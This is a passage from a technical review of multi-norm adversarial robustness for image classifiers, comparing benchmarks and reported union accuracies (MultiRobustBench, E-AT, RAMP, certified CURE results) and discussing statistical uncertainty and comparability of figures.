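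The smaller networks generally did better. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 tended to have higher ratios than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 with all four kinds of training, even L∞ training, where ResNet-101 had much higher clean accuracy. Dai and colleagues think larger networks overfit to the attacks they train on. Among the LPIPS-trained networks, though, the larger ones tended to do better under StAdv and ReColor attacks. A small network also isn't necessarily the best choice overall, since all three leaders by average score are WideResNet-28-10s, which are much larger than a ResNet-18.

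Longer training generally raised the average score and lowered the worst-case score. For the L∞ and L2 models, nearly all of the drop in the worst-case score came in the first 50 epochs.

A million synthetic training images improved the average score in every case, but their effect on the worst case varied:

| Trained against | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | higher | about the same |
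| L∞ | higher | about the same |
| L2 | higher | lower |
| L1, L2 and L∞ (SAT) | higher | higher |

The extra images helped the LPIPS-trained network against the norm and JPEG attacks but clearly hurt it against StAdv and ReColor. An average over nine attack types hides that loss because three are norm attacks and two are JPEG attacks.

This network's average score was 69.14, which Dai and colleagues call better than any on the leaderboard. But they used weaker norm attacks in these experiments, and they say elsewhere that the scores are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's. A 1.4-point lead over a model that faced stronger attacks does not show that the network is better.

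### Limits of the benchmark

For norm attacks, the leaderboard uses only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, targeted APGD and FAB. Dai and colleagues left out the other two to save time, because they test each model on 60 combinations of norm and strength. The benchmark therefore lacks Square Attack, which could catch gradient masking. It sets the same conditions for models as RobustBench, which reduces but does not remove the risk of masking. Most of the other attacks run for 20 iterations, or 40 for LPIPS, and a stronger search might lower the accuracies measured under them.

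Errors in acc* also affect the ratios. Dai and colleagues kept the reference checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the test set, so acc* is slightly higher than it would be for a network chosen without looking at the test images. A poor training run makes acc* too low, which raises every tested model's ratio on that attack.

The benchmark has been limited to CIFAR-10 because of the computation it requires, although Dai and colleagues hoped to add other datasets. In December 2025, its website still offered two CIFAR-10 leaderboards with the same nine attacks. The official ranking always uses all nine, but visitors can recalculate the scores for a subset and see how accuracy changes with attack strength for each type. These results are more useful than the overall score to anyone concerned with a particular attacker.

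MultiRobustBench applies one type of change at a time. CARBEN, a benchmark by Hsiung and colleagues (2022), applies several in sequence, including an L∞ change, a rotation and shifts in hue, brightness and contrast, and searches for the most damaging order. CARBEN is therefore closer than MultiRobustBench to the combined attacks that Tramèr and Boneh studied. Dai and colleagues object that CARBEN's colour changes and rotations are much weaker than ReColor and StAdv, which adjust the image pixel by pixel.

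### Suites of unforeseen attacks

The elastic and JPEG attacks come from an older suite by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), *Testing Robustness against Unforeseen Adversaries*. The suite tests models on attacks they were not trained against. It also includes adversarial fog, snow and Gabor noise (a striped texture). In these three attacks, the attacker optimises the pattern to fool the model instead of adding it at random.

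Kang and colleagues also divide by the accuracy of models trained on the attack, but they add up the accuracies over all strengths first:

UAR = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies) / (sum of the reference accuracies)

Suppose the reference accuracies are 80% at a low strength and 20% at a high one, and a model has 60% and 2%. UAR is (60 + 2)/(80 + 20), or 62%, while the mean of the two separate ratios, 75% and 10%, is 42.5%. UAR gives more weight to mild attacks, where the reference accuracies are high, while MultiRobustBench's average counts every strength equally. mUAR is the mean of the UARs for several attack types.

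Dai and colleagues argue that the difficulty of each attack type can still bias mUAR. That seems overstated, because every attack type already has its own references. The two measures differ in how they weight attack strengths within a type, and it isn't obvious that equal weights are better, because they let extreme settings count as much as realistic ones.

A successor to the suite, ImageNet-UA (2023), moves the test to ImageNet and adds 18 new attacks. Its main score is the average accuracy over a core set of attacks, which, like any average, can overstate robustness when the attacker can choose the most effective attack.

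### A per-image union over eight attacks

Croce and Hein did calculate a union for attacks outside the usual norms. They took WideResNet-28-10 networks that had trained on L1, L2 or L∞ changes, or on all three, and tested them on eight attacks that none of the networks had seen. Three were sparse: changing a few pixels, a small patch, or a frame around the edge. The other five came from Kang and colleagues' suite: fog, snow, Gabor noise, elastic and L∞ JPEG. They added a PAT model, which is a ResNet-50. All figures are percentages:

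| Training | Clean | Average of eight | Hardest attack | Union of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 94.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 (JPEG) | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 81.9 | 30.5 | 5.1 (JPEG) | 2.0 |
| L2 | 87.8 | 29.6 | 13.2 (few pixels) | 4.5 |
| L1 | 83.5 | 34.9 | 20.6 (snow) | 8.6 |
| PAT | 82.6 | 33.9 | 13.7 (JPEG) | 8.0 |
| AVG | 82.0 | 38.0 | 21.1 (snow) | 10.9 |
| MSD | 81.0 | 38.7 | 26.4 (snow) | 12.9 |
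| SAT | 80.5 | 38.9 | 29.0 (snow) | 13.8 |
| MAX | 80.1 | 39.7 | 32.7 (frames) | 15.3 |
| E-AT | 79.1 | 40.4 | 30.5 (frames) | 15.9 |

Training on several norms helped against attacks that are not norm-bounded. E-AT's union accuracy is almost twice that of the best model trained on one threat model, with a loss of about four points in clean accuracy. PAT, which is designed to generalise to unseen attacks, did slightly worse than training on L1 alone, but it uses a different architecture, so its result is less directly comparable than the others.

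With eight varied attacks, accuracy under the hardest attack is a poor guide to union accuracy. The gap is 14.6 points for E-AT and 17.4 for MAX, whereas with the three norms it was at most 1.7 points for these training methods. Ranking the two methods by accuracy under each one's hardest attack would put MAX first, but E-AT has the higher union accuracy.

The attacks still succeed largely on the same images. If they succeeded independently of one another on the images that E-AT classifies correctly without an attack, E-AT's union accuracy would be around 0.3% instead of 15.9%.

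A classifier that always answers "frog" would have 10% union accuracy here, more than PAT and all the single-norm models but less than every multi-norm model. Croce and Hein's results therefore show that current models can beat a constant answer, though they tested fewer attacks than Dai and colleagues, each at a single setting.

The two studies differ most in their results for elastic attacks. In Croce and Hein's test, elastic was the easiest of the eight attacks to withstand for every multi-norm model, with accuracy of 57% to 60%. In MultiRobustBench, elastic attacks were among the hardest for most defences. Both studies used the elastic attack from Kang and colleagues' suite, so the results probably differ because MultiRobustBench's range extends to much greater strengths. Claims about robustness to elastic attacks are therefore hard to interpret without the attack strength.

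PAT's rank also differs between the two evaluations. It is second in MultiRobustBench's worst-case ranking, ahead of models trained with AVG, MAX and MSD, but below all three methods in Croce and Hein's union evaluation. One possible reason is that MultiRobustBench includes LPIPS attacks, which PAT uses in training, while Croce and Hein's evaluation does not. Differences in the scores and in some of the models could also explain the change.

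### RobustBench and Auto-ART

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank models' robustness to L∞ and L2 changes on separate lists, so even a model on both lists has no union accuracy there. Its maintainers invite stronger attacks and evaluations adapted to particular defences. These can correct a model's accuracy on a given list, but they don't add the results in other norms needed to calculate union accuracy.

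*Auto-ART*, an April 2026 preprint, tries to supply those results for ten models from the CIFAR-10 L∞ list as of March 2026. The abstract reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness, but that figure is the drop from L∞ accuracy to the worst case, as described earlier. The average is 12.3 points below L∞ accuracy, so the gap between average and worst case is only 11.2 points.

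The worst case here is the lowest separate accuracy, not a per-image union, which could be lower still.

Even the drop of 23.5 points is probably much too small. One of the ten models is a large L∞-trained network by Gowal and colleagues. In Croce and Hein's tests, its accuracy was 57.5 points lower under L1 perturbations, at a budget of 12, than under L∞ perturbations. *Auto-ART* reports a standard deviation of 1.8 points for the drop across its ten models, which means that no model can be more than about six points from the mean. This network's drop in the *Auto-ART* tests must therefore have been less than 30 points.

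The L1 test explains at least part of the difference. *Auto-ART* uses only one L1 attack, EAD, with budgets of 1, 3, 5 and 10. EAD is weaker than L1-APGD, but the earlier comparison of L1 attacks showed that it still fools ordinary L∞-trained networks on most images at a budget of 12. The smaller budgets therefore probably explain more of the difference than the choice of attack does.

*Auto-ART* also reports a "competitiveness ratio" and a "stability constant", and credits both to Dai and colleagues. Its ratio divides a model's mean accuracy across norms by that model's best accuracy in any one norm, whereas MultiRobustBench divides by the accuracy of a separately trained reference. Its stability constant is the standard deviation of the model's accuracies. Scores with these names are not comparable between the two benchmarks.

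## Reading the reported figures on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The highest union accuracies reported at the usual budgets seem to be 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet, both from Jiang and Singh's 2024 paper on RAMP. Croce and Hein reported 51.2% and 26.7% with E-AT in 2022. The increase is weak evidence of progress because the two papers used different attacks, training settings and numbers of test images, and some of their other results show the opposite trend.

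### What an L∞ ranking hides

Croce and Hein fine-tuned five CIFAR-10 networks with E-AT for three epochs each. The networks had been trained only against L∞ changes, and most were close to the best available at the time. The figures are percentages, and "extra data" means 500,000 additional training images.

| Network | Extra data | L∞ before | Union before | L∞ after | Union after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
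| ResNet-50 | no | 50.9 | 5.0 | 46.0 | 43.4 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | no | 56.6 | 8.5 | 49.3 | 46.2 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Carmon) | yes | 59.1 | 8.0 | 52.6 | 48.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Gowal) | yes | 62.9 | 10.8 | 53.9 | 50.1 |
| WideResNet-70-16 (Gowal) | yes | 65.6 | 8.1 | 54.3 | 51.2 |

Before fine-tuning, the WideResNet-70-16 had the best L∞ accuracy of the five models but only the third-best union accuracy, 8.1%. A much smaller ResNet-18 trained with MAX has an L∞ accuracy of 45.7%, lower than any of theirs, but its union accuracy of 44.0% is about four times their best.

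Fine-tuning raised the large WideResNet-34-20's L1 accuracy from 8.1% to 58.3% and its L2 accuracy from 66.9% to 78.2%, but lowered its L∞ accuracy by 11.3 points. A leaderboard that measures only L∞ accuracy would therefore rank the fine-tuned network below the original, even though an attacker with a choice of norms can fool the original on more than nine images in ten.

L∞ accuracy was still a good guide to which network to start from, since the networks rank in the same order by union accuracy after fine-tuning as by their original L∞ accuracy. Networks further down the table also tend to be larger and to use more extra data, which may explain part of this match. Starting from an undefended network worked much less well. A ResNet-18 reached 29.8% union accuracy after three epochs of E-AT and 40.0% after 15, and its clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 76.0%.

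Fine-tuning for three epochs takes little time compared with full training, but it is still slow on a model as large as the WideResNet-70-16. One epoch with extra data took more than 10,000 seconds, so the whole run took over eight hours.

### Results up to 2024

The two papers share the usual budgets but differ in how they tested:

| Results | Year | Budgets (L∞, L2, L1) | Attacks | Test images |
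|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT paper, CIFAR-10, from scratch | 2022 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | two APGD attacks | not stated |
| E-AT paper, CIFAR-10, large fine-tuned models | 2022 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | two APGD attacks | 1,000 |
| E-AT paper, ImageNet, fine-tuned | 2022 | 4/255, 2, 255 | two APGD attacks | not stated |
| RAMP paper, CIFAR-10, from scratch | 2024 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | AutoAttack | not stated |
| RAMP paper, CIFAR-10, large fine-tuned models | 2024 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | AutoAttack | all 10,000 |
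| RAMP paper, ImageNet, fine-tuned | 2024 | 4/255, 2, 255 | AutoAttack | all |

These are the union accuracies for CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch without extra data. The RAMP figures date from 2024 and the others from 2022. The ± figures show the variation between training runs.

| Method | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| AVG | 40.1 ± 0.8 | 45.1 ± 1.1 |
| SAT | 40.4 ± 0.7 | 45.7 ± 0.6 |
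| E-AT | 42.4 ± 0.7 | 46.4 ± 0.3 |
| MSD | 43.9 ± 0.8 | 46.9 ± 0.1 |
| MAX | 44.0 ± 0.7 | 47.4 ± 0.8 |
| RAMP | 44.6 ± 0.6 | 45.8 |

The MSD row comes from Croce and Hein's own retraining, not from the original model, whose reported 47.0% fell to 41.4% under their attacks.

RAMP has the highest union accuracy on the ResNet-18, but Jiang and Singh got it by giving RAMP's penalty more weight than in their default setting. With the default weight, RAMP had the same union accuracy as MAX (44.0%) and higher clean accuracy (82.1% against 80.4%).

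On the WideResNet-28-10, RAMP scores below the published results for MAX, MSD and E-AT. Jiang and Singh report a gain because they compare RAMP with their own rerun of E-AT, which reached only 44.0%. They reran E-AT because the code for Croce and Hein's experiment wasn't public.

The same problem affects the fine-tuned models. This table gives union accuracy for E-AT as first published, for Jiang and Singh's rerun of E-AT, and for RAMP. Every network first had L∞ training and was then fine-tuned for three epochs on CIFAR-10 or one epoch on ImageNet.

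| Dataset | Network | Extra data | E-AT, 2022 | E-AT, 2024 rerun | RAMP, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | no | 43.4 | 41.6 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-20 | no | 46.2 | 45.1 | 46.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 (Carmon) | yes | 48.7 | 47.9 | 52.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 (Gowal) | yes | 50.1 | 50.5 | 52.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 (Gowal) | yes | 51.2 | 51.6 | 53.3 |
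| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | no | 21.7 | 17.8 | 20.9 |
| ImageNet | XCiT-S | no | 26.7 | 23.4 | 29.1 |

RAMP beats the rerun of E-AT on all seven networks, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Against the original E-AT figures, its lead shrinks from 5.7 points to 2.4 on XCiT-S (a small vision transformer) and disappears on both ResNet-50s.

The two ImageNet reruns fell 3.9 and 3.3 points short of the originals, mostly because L1 accuracy was lower. It was 18.8% instead of 24.0% for the ResNet-50, and 23.8% instead of 28.4% for XCiT-S, while L∞ accuracy barely changed for the ResNet-50 and rose for XCiT-S. Training settings are a more likely cause than Jiang and Singh's extra attacks, since adding FAB and Square Attack makes little difference on most adversarially trained networks, at least on CIFAR-10. For XCiT-S, Jiang and Singh give a learning rate of 0.0001, compared with Croce and Hein's 0.0005. If they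 also used that lower rate for E-AT, the network may have stayed closer to its L∞-trained starting point, which would fit its higher L∞ and lower L1 accuracy.

The starting network also matters on ImageNet. Croce and Hein got 22.6% from a different L∞-trained ResNet-50, which is higher than RAMP's ResNet-50 result, and 23.6% from DeiT-S, another small transformer.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

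More recent papers report union accuracies, but on other datasets, at other perturbation budgets or with other definitions. The latest appear to be in *Robust CurveMoE* (August 2026), which reports 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, compared with 15.21% and 35.84% for MSD. The 39.65% is not an improvement on RAMP's 29.1% on ImageNet, because ImageNet-100 has only a tenth of ImageNet's classes and is easier.

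*S2O*, from March 2026, claims that adding its method to RAMP gives the best union accuracy for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at two sets of budgets, one with L∞ reduced to 2/255 and one with L2 raised to 1.5. RAMP alone had already reached 59.1% and 37.1% at those budgets, respectively, so readers can infer little from results there about the 44.6% at the usual budgets.

The highest recent CIFAR-10 figures labelled "union" are averages of L∞ and L2 accuracy, not union accuracies. *Generalist++* lists 55.67% for a ResNet-18, which would be higher than every attack-based union accuracy above at the usual budgets. But the model's L∞ accuracy is only 46.24%, so its union accuracy can't be higher than that. The paper also lists 60.68% for a larger network, whose union accuracy can be at most 53.29%. Neither figure includes L1 attacks, which would probably lower the result much further.

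*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports a union on CIFAR-10, but the union covers a dozen attack types, including snow, colour changes and moved pixels, and excludes L1. Its figures therefore measure something different from a union over three norms.

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses multi-norm training at the usual scale. It trains CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models for 100 epochs, with joint L∞ and L1 attacks on ImageNet. A comparison with the ImageNet models above would have to account for their single epoch of multi-norm training.

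### How much a figure varies by chance

An accuracy p measured on n randomly chosen images has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 45% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.5 for 10,000. The true accuracy usually lies within two standard errors of the reported figure, so 45% on 1,000 images is compatible with a true accuracy of about 42% to 48%. When two models are tested on separate samples of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation only if the gap is more than four points.

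These errors describe how well a result would generalize to new images of the same kind. Someone who only wants the accuracy on CIFAR-10's own 10,000 test images can test all of them and has no sampling error. Small samples are still common on larger datasets. The tests of robust models in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026) started from all 10,000 test images on CIFAR-10 but only 1,000 images on ImageNet.

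Randomness in training also affects the reported figures. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned the same ResNet-18 with E-AT using five random seeds, union accuracy averaged 42.2% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so two single runs of the same method could easily differ by a point or two. Elsewhere, they report 41.2% for a run of the same length, and 43.1% after five epochs, 42.6% after seven, 42.8% after ten and 43.2% after 15. The dip at seven epochs is small enough that it needs no explanation beyond this randomness.

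Some of the differences in the tables are much larger than this variation. The WideResNet-70-16's rise from 8.1% to 51.2% is about 24 standard errors. On the ResNet-18 trained from scratch, RAMP's lead over E-AT (2.2 points) is about 4.5 times its standard error, if the ± figures are standard deviations over three runs for E-AT and five for RAMP. By the same calculation, MAX's lead over E-AT (1.6 points) is 2.8 times its standard error, which is borderline with only three runs each. RAMP's lead over MAX (0.6 points) is only 1.2 times its standard error, so those two are effectively tied, and MAX and MSD are certainly tied.

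The gap between 53.3% and 51.2% is also inconclusive. Croce and Hein measured the lower figure on 1,000 images, and the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points. Jiang and Singh's comparison with their rerun is better evidence because both models were tested on the same 10,000 images. The gap there is 1.7 points, and the standard error is probably below 0.7. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so these standard errors don't include variation between seeds. Still, luck is a poor explanation for RAMP's wins on all seven networks, since one of two equally good methods would win all seven only about once in 64 tries. Jiang and Singh's settings may still have suited RAMP better than E-AT.

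### Comparing two models on the same images

Testing two models on the same images can detect much smaller differences between them than their standard errors suggest, because only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong are evidence of which is better.

Suppose an evaluator runs every attack in all three norms on models A and B, using the same 1,000 images:

| | Robust for B | Not robust for B |
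|---|---|---|
| Robust for A | 430 | 20 |
| Not robust for A | 40 | 510 |

Model A has 45% union accuracy and model B has 47%. If we treat the two results as coming from separate samples, the two-point gap is less than one standard error (2.2 points), which is too small to show which model is better.

But the models disagree on only 60 images, and B wins 40 of them. If the models were equally robust, each of these images would be as likely to favour A as B, like 60 tosses of a fair coin. A split of 40 to 20 or more uneven would then happen only about 1.3% of the time. This is McNemar's test. The standard error of the difference, with b images robust only for A and c robust only for B, is

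√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which here is 0.77 points, about a third of the value for separate samples.

The gain depends on how often the models agree. If 150 images were robust only for A and 170 only for B, the union accuracies could still be 45% and 47%, but the standard error of the difference would be 1.8 points. If the models were equally robust, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly 30% of the time. Two models fine-tuned from the same network probably agree on most images, so the test should work well for comparing methods such as E-AT and RAMP.

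Readers can't run this test from the accuracies alone. They need to know which images each model classified correctly under attack, which a paper could publish as a column of ones and zeros. The evaluator must combine each image's results across the norms before comparing the models, since one model can classify more images correctly than another under each norm separately, but fewer under all the norms at once.

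A paired test also compares only two particular networks. To show that one training method is better than another, researchers still have to train several networks with each.

### What makes two figures hard to compare

Apart from chance, several differences between evaluations can change a union accuracy by as much as a new method does:

- **Extra data.** Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10, trained with extra images, reached 50.1% after E-AT. Their WideResNet-34-20, a larger network trained without them, reached 46.2%.
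- **Architecture.** Moving from a ResNet-18 to a WideResNet-28-10 raised union accuracy by between three and just over five points for the five methods in Croce and Hein's comparison. The best and worst of these methods differ by four points on the ResNet-18. Croce and Hein also changed the training loss for the larger network, so architecture may not account for the whole increase.
- **Checkpoint selection.** For the ResNet-18s trained from scratch, Croce and Hein kept the most robust checkpoint from each run, while Jiang and Singh always used the last one. Picking the best checkpoint tends to raise a figure, so the table may slightly understate RAMP's lead over the older methods.
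- **Attacks.** The 2022 figures come from the two APGD attacks and the 2024 figures from all of AutoAttack. This also favours the older results, though probably by less than a point.
- **Budgets and norms.** A change in one budget can move union accuracy by more than ten points, and a union over L∞ and L2 is much easier than one that includes L1.
- **Training time.** An epoch of RAMP takes about twice as long as an epoch of E-AT. After five epochs of fine-tuning, RAMP's ResNet-18 had 43.6% union accuracy, compared with 43.1% for E-AT after five epochs and 42.8% after ten. RAMP stays ahead when both get similar computation, but by less than the usual variation between runs would allow anyone to confirm.

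Within one paper, most of these conditions are usually the same for every method. Gaps between methods in the same table are therefore more reliable than gaps between results from different papers, provided the researchers tuned the baselines as carefully as their own method.

### Certified union accuracy

All the figures so far come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of images for which a verifier proves that no change within the budget can alter the model's correct answer. For certified union accuracy, an image counts only if the verifier finds a proof for every norm.

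Interval bound propagation, a simple verifier, starts with the range of values each pixel can take and computes, layer by layer, the range of each later value in the network. It certifies the image if the lowest possible score for the true label is above the highest possible score for every other label.

The ranges can be too wide. Suppose two values in the network both equal the same pixel, which can lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Their difference is always zero, but a method that tracks the two ranges separately gives it a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors grow from layer to layer, so a verifier can fail to certify an image even when no attack on it could succeed, which makes certified accuracy a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

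In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2026) apply this idea to several norms with a family of training methods called CURE. CURE trains on interval bounds for L∞ and L2 rather than on attacked images alone. One version, CURE-Max, uses whichever norm gives the larger loss. CURE-Scratch adds a penalty that brings the two norms' bounds closer together and mixes in updates from ordinary training, much as RAMP does. CURE-Finetune starts from a network already trained for L∞ certification.

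A network trained only for L∞ has a certified union accuracy of 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 12.9% on TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 of ImageNet's classes. CURE raises these to 29.3% and 23.5%. The abstract reports that CURE improves union robustness "to" 25.8% and 10.6%, but those figures are the gains in percentage points.

These are the main CIFAR-10 results, as percentages of images certified at budgets of 8/255 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 1.0 in L1:

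| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| L2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| CURE-Max | 51.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 | 21.6 | 16.8 |
| CURE-Scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

The L∞ and L2 budgets are the usual ones, but the L1 budget is 1.0 instead of the usual 12. It adds little to the L2 budget, because a total change of 1.0 spread evenly over four or more values has an L2 norm of at most 0.5 and is already inside the L2 ball. On TinyImageNet, the L∞, L2 and L1 budgets are 1/255, 36/255 and 72/255. That L1 budget is about 0.28, compared with 255 for the attack-based ImageNet results.

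The samples are also small, because Jiang and colleagues certified the images with α,β-CROWN, a more precise but slow verifier that repeatedly splits the problem into smaller parts. They used 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 170 from TinyImageNet. The 10.6-point gain on TinyImageNet therefore amounts to 18 images, and the 23.5% figure has a standard error of more than three points.

CURE's 29.3% and RAMP's 44.6% can't be ranked against each other, because RAMP's true union accuracy could be lower than 44.6% and CURE's could be higher than 29.3%. The two figures also come from different networks (CURE uses one with seven layers) and very different L1 budgets. With still smaller budgets of 2/255 in L∞, 0.25 in L2 and 0.5 in L1, CURE-Scratch has a certified union accuracy of 61.2%. That is higher than any of the attack-based figures above, but it doesn't show that a seven-layer network is more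 robust than a WideResNet-70-16.

Certifying the attack-trained models wouldn't solve the problem, because verifiers often give very loose bounds for networks that weren't trained for certification. In a test by Jiang and colleagues, a network trained with PGD in L2 had only 10.2% certified L2 accuracy at a budget of 0.5, compared with 56.6% for one trained for certification. Croce and Hein's L2-trained ResNet-18 kept 68.7% accuracy under attack at the same budget, so the low certified figure may be due more to the verifier than to the network.

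Attacks and certificates are most useful when applied to the same model. If both use the same images and budgets, the true union accuracy must lie between the two results. Clean accuracy is also an upper limit, so CURE-Finetune's union accuracy at CURE's budgets should be between about 29% and 40%. Running a strong attack in each norm would narrow that range.
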